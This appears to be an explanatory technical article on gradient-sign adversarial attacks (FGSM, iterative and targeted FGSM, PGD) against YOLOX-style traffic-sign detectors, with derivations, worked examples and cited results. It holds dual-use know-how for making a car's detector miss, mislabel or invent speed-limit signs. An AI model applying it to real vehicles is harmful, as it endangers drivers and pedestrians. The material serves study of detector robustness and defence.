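# Gradient-sign attacks on traffic-sign detectors in autonomous driving: FGSM and its iterative targeted form

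## How a one-stage detector finds traffic signs

A gradient-sign attack alters an image so that a neural network gives a wrong output. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether slightly raising or lowering its value would make the output worse, then shifts every pixel by a small amount in the worse direction. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this once. Iterative versions repeat it in smaller steps, and a targeted version pushes the network toward an output the attacker chose. Researchers first tried these attacks on networks that assign one label to a whole image. A traffic-sign detector also has to locate the signs in a car's camera images, and the same method can make it miss a sign, mislabel one or report signs on an empty road.

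Carmakers increasingly build sign recognition into the vehicles they sell (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). The output can act directly on the car. In one simulated vehicle, a controller brakes or accelerates according to the speed limit that the detector reports (AbdElSalam, Ali and colleagues, 2023, *A Digital Twin prototype for traffic sign recognition*). Sign recognition works from camera images alone (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*), so other sensors, such as laser scanners that measure shape and distance, offer little help when the detector is wrong. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the deep-learning models that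 recognize road signs and track the car ahead as vulnerable.

### Detecting a sign and classifying it

Sign recognition combines detection, which locates a sign in a street scene, with classification, which names the sign in an already cropped picture. A pure classifier returns one label per crop, so its only possible mistake is a wrong label. A detector receives the whole scene and may return any number of boxes, so it can make more kinds of mistakes. Most of the attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues survey target classifiers, and their success rates do not necessarily apply to detectors.

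The detector experiments repeatedly use two datasets of street scenes. The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (2013) has 900 images of German roads at 1360 by 800 pixels. Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (2016) has about 100,000 images from China at 2048 by 2048 pixels, with 221 classes of sign. Signs take up little of these images. When a detector shrinks an image from 2048 to 640 pixels wide, a sign 64 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide.

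A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector skips the proposal step. *What is YOLOv8* (2024) traces the move away from two-stage detection to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), introduced in 2015, in which a single network predicts boxes and class probabilities from the pixels in one pass. YOLO is faster than two-stage detectors, which *A survey of Object Classification and Detection based on 2D/3D data* (2019) attributes to the smaller number of proposals YOLO considers.

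The example here is YOLOX, a detector in the YOLO family from the Chinese company Megvii. In *YOLOX*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) timed its small version at 9.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, not counting the time taken to filter the boxes afterwards. In *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Nader, Hatab and colleagues trained this small version on speed-limit signs from both collections, then attacked it with FGSM and its iterative form. Their detector distinguishes ten speed limits from 15 to 120, including 50.

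### From pixels to 8,400 candidates

Suppose a camera image, resized to 640 by 640 pixels, shows one "speed limit 50" sign beside the road. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so the network's input is 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers.

The first part of the network, the backbone, passes these numbers through many layers of small filters. Out come feature maps: grids in which every cell holds a list of numbers that summarise one patch of the image. YOLOX makes its predictions from three such grids. Their cells stand 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, so the grids measure 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. The fine grid serves mainly for small objects and the coarse grid for large ones. (Nader and colleagues name a backbone called Darknet53, whereas Ge and colleagues gave the small YOLOX a different one, a modified CSPNet. The grids are the same size either way.)

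Every cell yields exactly one candidate, a raw prediction of a box:

$$80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2 = 6{,}400 + 1{,}600 + 400 = 8{,}400.$$

MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8* gives the same sum for YOLOv8, a later model with the same three grids. Earlier YOLO versions made three predictions per cell, each starting from a preset box shape called an anchor. An appendix to *Phantom Sponges* (2022) gives their total as 25,200 for an image of this size. Ge and colleagues removed the anchors and reduced the three predictions per cell to one.

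A YOLOX candidate consists of four box values, one objectness score and one score per class. With ten speed limits that makes 15 numbers, or 126,000 for the whole image. The four box values are relative to the cell. For a cell in column $i$ and row $j$ of a grid with spacing $s$, Megvii's *yolo_head.py*, the program file for this part of the network, converts the raw outputs $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$ into a centre, a width and a height in pixels:

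$$c_x = (t_x + i)\,s, \qquad c_y = (t_y + j)\,s, \qquad w = s\,e^{t_w}, \qquad h = s\,e^{t_h}.$$

At column 50, row 30 of the fine grid, where $s = 8$, raw outputs of 0.5, 0.25, 1.61 and 1.61 give a box centred at (404, 242) that is about 40 pixels wide and 40 high.

Objectness is the candidate's score for containing any object, and each class score is for one speed limit. A logistic function maps each of these 11 scores separately to the range from 0 to 1, so the class scores need not add up to 1.

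The network computes all 8,400 candidates for every image, even one of an empty road. It normally reports no boxes for an empty road only because every candidate gets a low score, since training with a loss function has taught the network to score background low.

### From 8,400 candidates to one box

Two filters turn the candidates into the detector's report. The first is a confidence threshold. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.dense_heads.yolox_head*, a widely available implementation of YOLOX, a candidate's score is its objectness multiplied by its highest class score:

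$$\text{score} = \text{objectness} \times \max_k \,(\text{score for class } k).$$

If the candidate above has an objectness of 0.96 and a score of 0.93 for the class "50", the product is 0.89. A candidate over a patch of sky might have an objectness of 0.002, so its product can't exceed 0.002 whatever its class score. The program discards every candidate whose product is below the threshold. The user chooses the threshold. Megvii's demonstration command for YOLOX uses 0.25, while Nader and colleagues counted only detections of at least 0.8. A low threshold keeps more faint and distant signs but also more false detections.

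Several candidates usually survive around a real sign, because neighbouring cells produce nearly the same box. The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes these duplicates. It relies on a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ share}}{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ cover together}}.$$

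IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two 40 × 40 pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 4 pixels, they share 36 × 40 = 1,440 pixels and together cover 1,760, so their IoU is 1,440 / 1,760 = 0.82. With an offset of 8 pixels, the width of one cell in the fine grid, the IoU drops to 1,280 / 1,920 = 0.67.

NMS sorts the surviving boxes by score, keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains until it has kept or deleted every box. Suppose three candidates of the class "50" passed the threshold: the one with 0.89, a second with 0.84 that lies 4 pixels to its right, and a third with 0.71 that lies 8 pixels to its left. The second and third have IoUs of 0.82 and 0.67 with the first. Both values exceed the limit of 0.45 set in Megvii's demonstration command,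 so NMS deletes both boxes. The detector reports one box labelled "speed limit 50" with a score of 0.89.

NMS removes only duplicate boxes. A false box elsewhere in the image stays if it doesn't overlap a higher-scoring one, and attacks exploit this. OpenMMLab's version also treats each class separately, so a "50" box and an "80" box on the same sign can both remain.

Newer YOLO models have changed parts of this pipeline. YOLOv8, which Ultralytics released in January 2023, has no objectness score. MMYOLO lists the removal of the objectness branch and its loss term among the main differences from YOLOv5. Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained* shows the same layout in YOLO11 and the company's latest release, YOLO26, with one branch for boxes and one for classes. These models use only the highest class score to separate signs from background. YOLO26 can also run without NMS, using a second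 set of output layers trained to give one prediction per object, but NMS remains the default. An attack that works by raising objectness therefore applies to YOLOX and the original YOLOv5 but needs a different objective against YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26. The version number alone can be misleading, because Ultralytics also distributes YOLOv5u, a version of YOLOv5 with the newer output layers and no objectness score.

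### Counting right and wrong boxes

Researchers score a detector by matching its boxes against the true ones. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen minimum. Nader and colleagues set that minimum at 0.75, so the box that was 4 pixels off would pass and the one that was 8 pixels off would fail, although a driver would call both correct.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Suppose a test scene has four "speed limit 50" signs and the detector reports five boxes. Three boxes are right and two mark places without such a sign. The detector misses the fourth sign. Precision is therefore 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75.

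Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it step by step admits the five boxes one after another:

| Score of the box admitted | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.85 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.55 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

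Average precision condenses such a table into one number. It is the sum of the precision values at each row that adds a correct box, divided by the number of true signs, here (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. The missed sign contributes zero. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions of all classes, so if the "80" signs in the same test had an average precision of 0.81, the mAP for the two classes would be 0.75. Many benchmarks also average over several IoU minimums, commonly from 0.5 to 0.95.

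In the last row of the table, the spurious box at 0.55 reduces precision from 0.75 to 0.60 but leaves average precision unchanged, because no correct box comes after it. A detector can therefore report many low-scoring false signs while lowering mAP only slightly. For an attack that produces spurious boxes, precision at the threshold the car uses is more informative than mAP.

Nader and colleagues treated the detector's own output on the unaltered image as the ground truth, so their precision and recall measure how much an attack changes that output. A sign already missed on the clean image does not count against the detector.

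### Perturbations, attackers and three kinds of failure

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a model gives a wrong output. If $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the model receives $x + \delta$. The attacks in question here keep every single pixel value within a perturbation limit, ε:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere between 116 and 124. Some authors write the same limit as 4/255, or about 0.016. The limit applies only to the size of each change, so the attacker may alter all 1,228,800 values at once. Stickers and printed patches are limited to a small area but can change it as strongly as the attacker likes, and people can see them.

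Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel, as FGSM requires. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may only be able to submit images and observe the outputs. Such an attacker can train a substitute network on the real network's outputs and run a white-box attack on the substitute, a method Pavlitska and colleagues trace to Papernot and colleagues in 2017. The altered images often fool the original network too. Lu and colleagues, also in 2017, computed altered stop signs against Faster R-CNN, and the same signs fooled YOLOv2 without further adjustment.

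A detector under attack can fail in three ways. The first is missing a real sign, which happens when the scores of all the candidates around it fall below the threshold, and this lowers recall. In 2018, Song and colleagues made YOLOv2 miss stop signs by covering them with computed patterns. Zolfi and colleagues later achieved a similar effect with a translucent sticker on the camera lens.

In a misclassification, the detector draws the box in the right place but gives it the wrong label, because another class has scored higher than the correct one. In an example that Pavlitska and colleagues reproduce, stickers caused a YOLO detector to classify a 100 km/h sign as a 40 km/h sign. This error lowers both precision and recall, because the 40 km/h detection is a false positive and the missed 100 km/h sign is a false negative.

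The third failure is the spurious box, where a candidate over road, sky or foliage rises above the threshold and the detector reports a sign that isn't there. This lowers precision, but recall can stay the same if the real signs keep their boxes. Song and colleagues also produced this effect, with patterns that made the detector report nonexistent objects. Such an attack can target many candidates. In the image with the single "50" sign, a 40-pixel box covers about 25 of the 6,400 cells in the fine grid, and nearly all the other cells lie over background.

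## The single-step attack: FGSM

Training a detector and attacking it with FGSM both start by calculating a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from a desired output. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on given images, while FGSM keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as a fast alternative to an earlier method that ran a slow optimisation for every image.

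### Deriving the step

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on image $x$, and let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to pixel value $i$: the amount by which the loss changes per unit increase in that value. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

This linear approximation replaces the curved surface of the loss with the flat plane that touches it at $x$. The attacker now wants the largest possible $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ with every $|\delta_i|$ at most ε. Each term contains one pixel value, and the limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best change is +ε. Where it is negative, the best change is −ε, because the product is then positive again. Together these choices give FGSM:

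$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Every term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$, so the predicted gain in loss is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient value, so a pixel value with almost no influence moves as far as a very influential one. This happens because the attack limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the best perturbation would be proportional to $g$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both results from one general rule.

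### A four-pixel example

Take a grey image of four pixels, with ε = 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and these invented gradient values:

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Change | New value | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +0.03 | +4 | 124 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64 | −0.01 | −4 | 60 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 200 | +0.02 | +4 | 204 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 31 | −0.04 | −4 | 27 | 0.16 |

The total gain is 4 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.40. Brightening all four pixels by 4 would change them just as much but gain nothing, since 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0. Changing only the most influential pixel by 4 would gain 0.16. Choosing each sign by coin toss would gain zero on average.

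### Why invisible changes add up

Suppose the gradient values for all 1,228,800 inputs of a 640 by 640 colour image have an average size of 0.000001, an illustrative figure. With ε = 4, one pixel value then adds 0.000004 to the loss, and all of them together add

$$4 \times 1{,}228{,}800 \times 0.000001 \approx 4.9.$$

Binary cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no scores, illustrates the size of that gain. If the right answer is "yes" and the score is $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$. A candidate over a real sign with an objectness of 0.96 has a loss of 0.04. If the whole gain of 4.9 fell on that candidate, its objectness would drop to about 0.007.

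Random noise of the same strength changes the loss far less than FGSM. Its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas those of adversarial noise add up, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note. The sum of the random contributions therefore typically grows with the square root of the number of values. If all gradient values had the same size, noise of ±4 would typically change the loss by 0.004, about 1,100 times less than FGSM.

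Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, so the total effect grows with $n$ even if the change to each input stays the same size. They also pointed out that an ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per value and discards finer differences, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes around the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They nevertheless changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε equal to that step.

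The gain grows more slowly than $\varepsilon m n$ suggests, because $m$ shrinks as $n$ increases. Designers normally give a neuron with more inputs smaller starting weights, so that its output keeps the same spread. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, as a result, the summed gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs in untrained networks of almost all the designs common at the time. Going from 320 by 320 to 640 by 640 pixels would quadruple the number of values but only double the gain at a fixed $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after training, but stronger regularisation, which penalises overly sensitive solutions, weakened it.

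### The algorithm for a detector

To attack YOLOX, the attacker needs one number that summarises all 8,400 candidates, and the training loss already does this. For one image, the attack runs as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** Run the image through the network and keep all the raw candidates. The confidence threshold and NMS play no part here.
2. **Labels.** Decide what counts as the right output. On a live camera stream nobody has marked the true boxes, so Nader and colleagues used the detector's own predictions above 0.5 as pseudo-labels.
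3. **Loss.** Calculate the loss of each candidate and add them up: $L = \sum_k L_k$.
4. **Backward pass.** Apply the chain rule from the loss back through every layer to the image. The result is one gradient value for each input value.
5. **Step.** Take the sign of each gradient value, multiply it by ε and add it to the image.
6. **Clipping.** Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

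The whole attack costs one forward and one backward pass, roughly as much as training on a single image once.

The loss in step 3 can include several terms, and the choice of terms strongly affects the result. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, wrote the YOLOv4 loss as the sum of an objectness, a localisation and a classification term. Nader and colleagues set the localisation term to zero and used binary cross-entropy for the others. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked YOLOv8 with its full training loss, altering each 640 by 640 frame before the detector received it.

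Pseudo-labels also have an advantage in testing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that networks trained on FGSM images could learn to infer the true label from the perturbation, because a single step computed with the true label leaves a regular pattern. The networks then scored better on attacked images than on clean ones. To avoid this, the paper recommends computing the perturbation with the network's most likely prediction instead of the true label.

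Clipping slightly weakens the attack. If pixel 3 in the example had started at 253, it could have risen only to 255, and the total gain would have been 0.36 instead of 0.40. In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) ran FGSM on driving images against DETR, a transformer-based detector, with ε at 0.1 of the pixel range. The average change was only 0.092, presumably because clipping cut some changes short.

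### The targeted version

Plain FGSM pushes the output away from a label without regard to where it ends up. In the targeted version, the attacker writes down the desired false output $y'$ and lowers the loss toward it, so the step has the opposite sign:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y')\big).$$

For a classifier, $y'$ is one wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues used the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. For a detector, $y'$ can be a list of boxes, such as one that labels a "50" sign as "80" or one that marks a sign on empty road. For a single yes-or-no score, the untargeted and targeted versions give the same step, because raising the loss for "sign" and lowering the loss for "no sign" both push the score down. With ten speed limits and thousands of candidate boxes, the steps generally differ.

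Nader and colleagues subtract the gradient in their formula for plain FGSM and leave out the sign function, although their text describes an attack that raises the loss. Combined with pseudo-labels, the printed formula would strengthen the detector's existing output, so it is probably a misprint.

### What limits a single step

The derivation holds only while the gradient stays roughly the same along the step. Suppose the loss in the four-pixel example actually rises by $0.10\,t - 0.01\,t^2$ when every pixel moves $t$ levels in its FGSM direction. At $t = 4$ the gain is 0.24 instead of the predicted 0.40. The gain peaks at 0.25 for $t = 5$, so raising ε beyond 5 levels would weaken the attack. It falls to 0.16 at $t = 8$ and to zero at $t = 10$.

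Kurakin and colleagues measured this levelling off when they applied the one-step targeted attack to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at both ε = 4 and ε = 8, then rose to 29.5% at ε = 16. Plain FGSM gave error rates of about 63% to 69% across the range from ε = 2 to ε = 32.

Detectors have a further difficulty, because many candidates depend on the same pixels. Let candidate A have the gradient from the four-pixel example and let candidate B have another:

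| Pixel | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −4 |
| 2 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +4 |
| 3 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +4 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −4 |

An attack on either candidate alone would gain 0.40. The joint attack gains only 0.32 in total, 0.08 from A and 0.24 from B. The same change helps the attack on both candidates only at pixel 3. At every other pixel, a change that helps the attack on one candidate hinders the attack on the other. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same restriction in classifiers with several classes, where usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class. In a detector, the conflict is likely to be strongest between neighbouring candidates because they depend on largely the same patch of the image.

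An attacker can ease both problems by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Choi and Tian measured how much this helps on the KITTI driving dataset, where their YOLOv4 detector found cars, cyclists and pedestrians with an mAP of 80.10%. One step on the objectness loss at ε = 8 lowered mAP by 27.31 percentage points, while ten steps with a limit of only ε = 2 lowered it by 42.64 points. The single step did less damage even with four times the perturbation limit, so its method restricted it rather than the limit.

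### The linearity explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations fool networks because the networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and in a linear model with many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. An earlier guess blamed extreme nonlinearity, with adversarial images sitting in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

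They supported this with experiments on handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a linear model with a logistic function on top, FGSM gives the exact worst case. One such model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised it to 99% with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. For a deep network, they varied ε along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers covered long continuous stretches, which does not fit the idea that such errors occur in scattered pockets. They also tested a strongly nonlinear network whose units respond only near particular points. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more linear deep network.

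The main objection is to the claim that more pixels make the problem worse. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs. But if weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the model's response to the image itself grows just as fast, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about fifty times as many pixels, and fitted a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 of the pixel range in both cases, so the classifier for the larger images was no easier to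 fool.

Tanay and Griffin's second argument is a counterexample. They made two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half. The only way to change its classification was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which would change a person's classification too. So linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along the directions of little variation without misclassifying more ordinary images.

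Tanay and Griffin's objection shows that the number of pixels alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is, but it does not refute the square-root growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits by interpolation, so neighbouring pixels mostly repeated each other, and the network's response to the image grew along with its response to the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues started from random weights, which are not matched to the image. A trained network's vulnerability therefore depends on what its weights have learned and how strongly its training was regularised.

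Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and they computed exactly where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. This would not matter if the gradient stayed about the same from piece to piece, but it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. That is strong evidence against near-perfect linearity but weaker evidence against FGSM's working principle, since the loss keeps rising as long as the gradient along the way still points partly in the direction of the step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term predicted the measured damage closely, which suggests that the gradient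 often does point partly that way.

More recent work proposes other causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and activating one partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this overlap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric explanation. They studied a standard classifier of small colour images with 3,072 input values and estimated that the images it confidently assigns to one class extend in about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of that class occupy about 20. A set that extends in nearly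 every dimension lies close to every image, so a short step is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

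## Repeating the step toward a chosen output

Iterative FGSM takes several smaller steps instead of FGSM's single full step and recalculates the gradient after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as the "basic iterative method", along with a targeted version that moves toward an output the attacker chooses.

### Iterative FGSM

The attacker chooses a perturbation limit ε, a smaller step size α and a number of steps. The attack then runs as follows:

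1. **Start.** Set $x_0 = x$, the original image.
2. **Gradient.** Run the current image $x_t$ forward and backward through the network to get the gradient of the loss. The labels stay the same throughout.
3. **Step.** Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. **Clipping.** If a value is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit. As in FGSM, also keep it between 0 and 255.
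5. **Repeat** from step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

As a formula, with $y$ for the labels:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big\}.$$

After each step, the attack clips every pixel to within ε of its value in the original image, so the total change to any pixel never exceeds ε, regardless of the number of steps.

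Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel value to reach the limit, with a few steps to spare. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

### Two steps on four pixels

In the four-pixel example, the loss rose by $0.10\,t - 0.01\,t^2$ after $t$ levels in the FGSM direction, so one full step of 4 levels gained 0.24. Here is a loss that behaves this way, with $\delta_i$ for the change to pixel $i$:

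$$\text{gain} = 0.03\,\delta_1 - 0.01\,\delta_2 - 0.0075\,\delta_2^2 + 0.02\,\delta_3 - 0.0025\,\delta_3^2 - 0.04\,\delta_4.$$

Its gradient at the original image is the one used before. Now let the attacker take two steps of α = 2 instead of one step of 4:

| Pixel | Original value | First gradient | After step 1 | New gradient | After step 2 | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +0.03 | 122 | +0.03 | 124 | 124 |
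| 2 | 64 | −0.01 | 62 | +0.02 | 64 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | +0.02 | 202 | +0.01 | 204 | 204 |
| 4 | 31 | −0.04 | 29 | −0.04 | 27 | 27 |

The gradient of pixel 2 changes sign after the first step, because darkening that pixel helps only for the first fraction of a level, so the second step moves the pixel back to 64. Together the two steps gain 0.12 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32, a third more than FGSM under the same limit. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it lowers pixel 2 all the way to 60, which reduces its gain by 0.08.

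More steps do not always help. A third step of 2 levels would darken pixel 2 again and reduce the gain to 0.31, while clipping would hold pixels 1 and 4 at their current values. The best value for pixel 2 is about 63.3, and steps of 2 levels keep overshooting it. Smaller steps would overshoot less, but the attacker would need more of them to move other pixels to the clipping limit.

The pixels in this example don't affect one another. In a real network, changing one pixel changes the gradients of others, and recalculating the gradient accounts for that too.

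### Lowering the loss toward a target

Iterative targeted FGSM repeats the targeted step toward a false output $y'$, with the same clipping:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y'))\big\}.$$

The minus sign makes each step lower the loss. A classifier's cross-entropy loss for class $y'$ is $-\log p(y' \mid x)$, which falls as the probability of $y'$ rises.

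Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class to force more serious mistakes, such as taking a dog for an airplane. ImageNet, the collection of photographs they used, has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed by confusing two breeds of sled dog.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured the accuracy of Inception v3 under both iterative attacks. It was about 78% on clean images:

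| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Accuracy after repeated untargeted steps was about the same as after a single targeted step. When the targeted step was repeated at ε = 8, the network was correct on fewer than 2% of images.

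These figures are for a classifier. In a detector, the untargeted and targeted forms also weight the candidates differently. Suppose the attacker wants to suppress two candidates, one with an objectness $p$ of 0.96 and one already down to 0.05. The untargeted form raises the loss for "sign", $-\ln p$, while the targeted form lowers the loss for "no sign", $-\ln(1-p)$. Both push the scores down, but the slopes of the two losses with respect to a candidate's raw score, before the logistic function, have sizes $1-p$ and $p$. The untargeted form therefore gives the strong candidate a weight of 0.04 and the nearly suppressed one 0.95, while the targeted form gives them 0.96 and 0.05. When suppressing the two candidates requires opposite changes to a pixel, the targeted form gives more weight to the change that suppresses the strong one.

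Repeating the step makes the attack less likely to work on a network the attacker doesn't know. Kurakin and colleagues took images altered with ε = 16 that fooled one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second, trained from different random starting weights. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the iterative untargeted ones and 13% of the iterative targeted ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network used to compute them.

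### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Each iteration takes a gradient step, then moves to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that repeated FGSM is essentially PGD applied to the negative of the loss. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, clipping every value finds the nearest permitted point, so clipping is the projection step.

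In practice, the difference is that iterative FGSM starts at the original image, while PGD usually starts at a random point within the limit. An attacker can run PGD from several such points and keep the best result. Either method can be untargeted or targeted.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset. The final losses were close together, although the perturbations were at angles of nearly 90 degrees to each other. So a single run of PGD usually finds a perturbation about as strong as any other run would.

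Extra steps and restarts mattered more against networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. With ε at 0.3 of the pixel range, their digit classifier was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. With twenty restarts, PGD reduced accuracy to 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps. The gap was wider on the colour photographs at ε = 8, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps of size 2 and 45.8% after 20. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated that network's robustness by about ten percentage points. For smaller ε, they found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

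### Two meanings of IT-FGSM

The names for these attacks overlap. The untargeted iterative attack is also called I-FGSM, as in the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), and Mądry and colleagues write it as FGSM with the number of steps as an exponent. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes an "Iterative Gradient Sign Method" whose formula has a target class and a minus sign, so it is the targeted attack despite its general name.

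IT-FGSM has two meanings in research on driving. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean iterative *targeted* FGSM, and *Securing DNN for smart vehicles* (Almutairi and Barnawi, 2023) later uses it the same way. In their speed-sign study, Nader and colleagues use it to mean plain *iterative* FGSM, which they describe as repeating FGSM to reach a higher loss, so their attack is untargeted.

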